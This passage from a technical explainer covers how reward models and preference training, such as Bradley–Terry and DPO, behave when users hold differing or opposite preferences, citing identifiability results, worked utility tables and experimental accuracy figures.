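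One two-way comparison per person isn't enough to identify how people's preferences differ, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If one half picks a reply with probability p, the other half picks it with probability 1 − p, so every comparison splits evenly across the population. This is true whatever β is, so the data can't show whether the groups disagree about length, humour or anything else.

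Opposite preferences cancel out in other populations too. If 60% of people like short replies, 20% like humour and 20% dislike it, pooled comparisons won't reveal the two humour groups. Every result would be the same if those two groups were instead split over formality.

However, exact opposites are a special case if the learner knows there are only two types of people. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses a weaker standard for this situation, generic identifiability, which allows a measure-zero set of exceptions, so parameters chosen at random would almost never be among them. The example with β and −β therefore doesn't by itself show that typical two-type populations can't be recovered.

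Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to ask each person to pick a favourite from three replies. Suppose a short, a medium and a long summary have utilities of −β, 0 and β, so people with a positive β like length and people with a negative β dislike it:

| Population | Picks short over long | Picks medium from all three |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% |
| Half have β = 1, half have β = −1 | 50% | 24% |
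| Half have β = 2, half have β = −2 | 50% | 12% |

The stronger the opposing views, the fewer people pick the compromise. Choices from a single set of three aren't enough to determine how strong those views are, because a population in which 59% are indifferent and the rest divide evenly between β = 2 and β = −2 would also pick medium 24% of the time. The learner needs answers about many different sets.

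A theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 gives conditions under which one such answer per person is enough to recover the whole distribution, given infinitely many people:

- Each person chooses from at least three options.
- The options' features vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Very large weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

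Randomly assigning questions can satisfy the third condition, but data from ordinary use may not satisfy it, since people who like jokes probably ask for more of them.

To find the groups in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type of person. Their algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, then retrains each copy with more weight on the people likely to belong to its type, and repeats. They tested it on three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per simulated person. The table shows how accurately the resulting models predicted each personality's choices:

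| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Hidden types, choosing from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Hidden types, choosing from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing from three helped with the opposites, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved with known types and plenty of data. It was also slightly lower for the third personality. Part of the gain may come from a choice from three carrying more information than a choice from two.

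### What standard training does with disagreement

If developers ignore these differences and fit a single utility, that utility still depends on the differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. This includes who is answering, the criteria they used to judge the replies, and their momentary mistakes.

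In one of their examples, a college admissions assistant learns whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but only 20% of users choose the reply that mentions it, so training favours leaving it out. If low-income users gained only 2 units, leaving it out would be better on average, but people who always choose what they prefer would give the same answers in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases using the comparisons alone.

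Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, the average chance that a reply beats another reply chosen at random. This ranking can match the ranking by average utility, for instance when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. The two rankings can diverge when people differ more systematically.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of user:

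| User type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so standard training ranks it first. The Bradley–Terry model limits how much a strong preference can count, because a person can't pick a reply more than 100% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

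The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer includes, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

Shirali and colleagues give a reason to aim for the average. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. Suppose again that user A's utilities for the short and long summaries are 2 and 0, and user B's are 0 and 1. The long summary has the higher minimum utility if we add 10 to both of A's utilities, but the short one does if we instead add 10 to both of B's. Neither change affects the comparisons or which summary has the higher average.

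It is still possible to protect minorities. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could get. Adding a constant to a group's utilities leaves its regret unchanged. In their test on opinion polls from four countries, the worst-off group's regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for standard training. Whether to prioritise the average or the worst-off group is a question of fairness that can't be answered from the data.

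Shirali and colleagues improve the estimate of average utility by using pairs of answers from the same person. As with τ, these pairs show how much choice probabilities vary between people, and the Bradley–Terry model approximately converts that into variation in utility. In a small simulation, standard DPO favoured compromise replies, while the corrected version favoured replies with higher average utility.

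The learner can avoid the approximation if one person of every type answers each comparison and it keeps only the unanimous answers. For the short and medium summaries above, all three types pick short 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is 1, exactly the sum of the three utility differences. But this method discards over 90% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method in a broad class that trains the language model directly must discard every disagreement to reliably find the best policy.

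In a test that fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot replies with simulated preferences about length, this approach raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation kept drawing answers until all three types agreed, so these figures don't account for the data lost by discarding answers. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the answers, but the developer must know each person's type and train more models.

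A developer who has only anonymous data can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each reply a range of utilities instead of a single number. They used HH-RLHF, in which people judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

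They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a model that judged each reply by the low end of its range. The second model was slightly less accurate on helpfulness. The method can't be used to determine whether a split comes from random mistakes or lasting differences between people, because it treats both alike. It also assumes a particular form for the ranges it estimates.

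### When two-way comparisons are enough

If the developer knows who gave each answer, two-way comparisons can reveal individual preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the utility gap between two replies can be inferred from how often a person picks each one, and that the gaps from enough sufficiently varied pairs determine all of that person's weights. With d features, this takes at least d different comparisons, and the learner has to ask each one many times to measure the probability of each choice. They consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have a great many features.

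*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that a few hidden features describe each item and that each user has their own preferences over those features. Because everyone's answers help to estimate the features, learning from many users together requires far fewer answers from each user than standard ranking methods do.

Chidambaram and colleagues' opinion-poll test also linked the 32 answers from each simulated person. Two-way comparisons were enough for their algorithm to form useful groups, though the gain in accuracy was small. The algorithm was more accurate than a single model by 2.9 percentage points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, but less accurate by 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

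Developers may not even need to know who gave each answer if they record how long it took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover a population's average preference from anonymous answers and their response times. It uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and tends to decide faster when the preference is stronger. Response times therefore provide information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone doesn't. Standard datasets don't yet include these times, and a slow answer could also mean that the replies took a long time to read.
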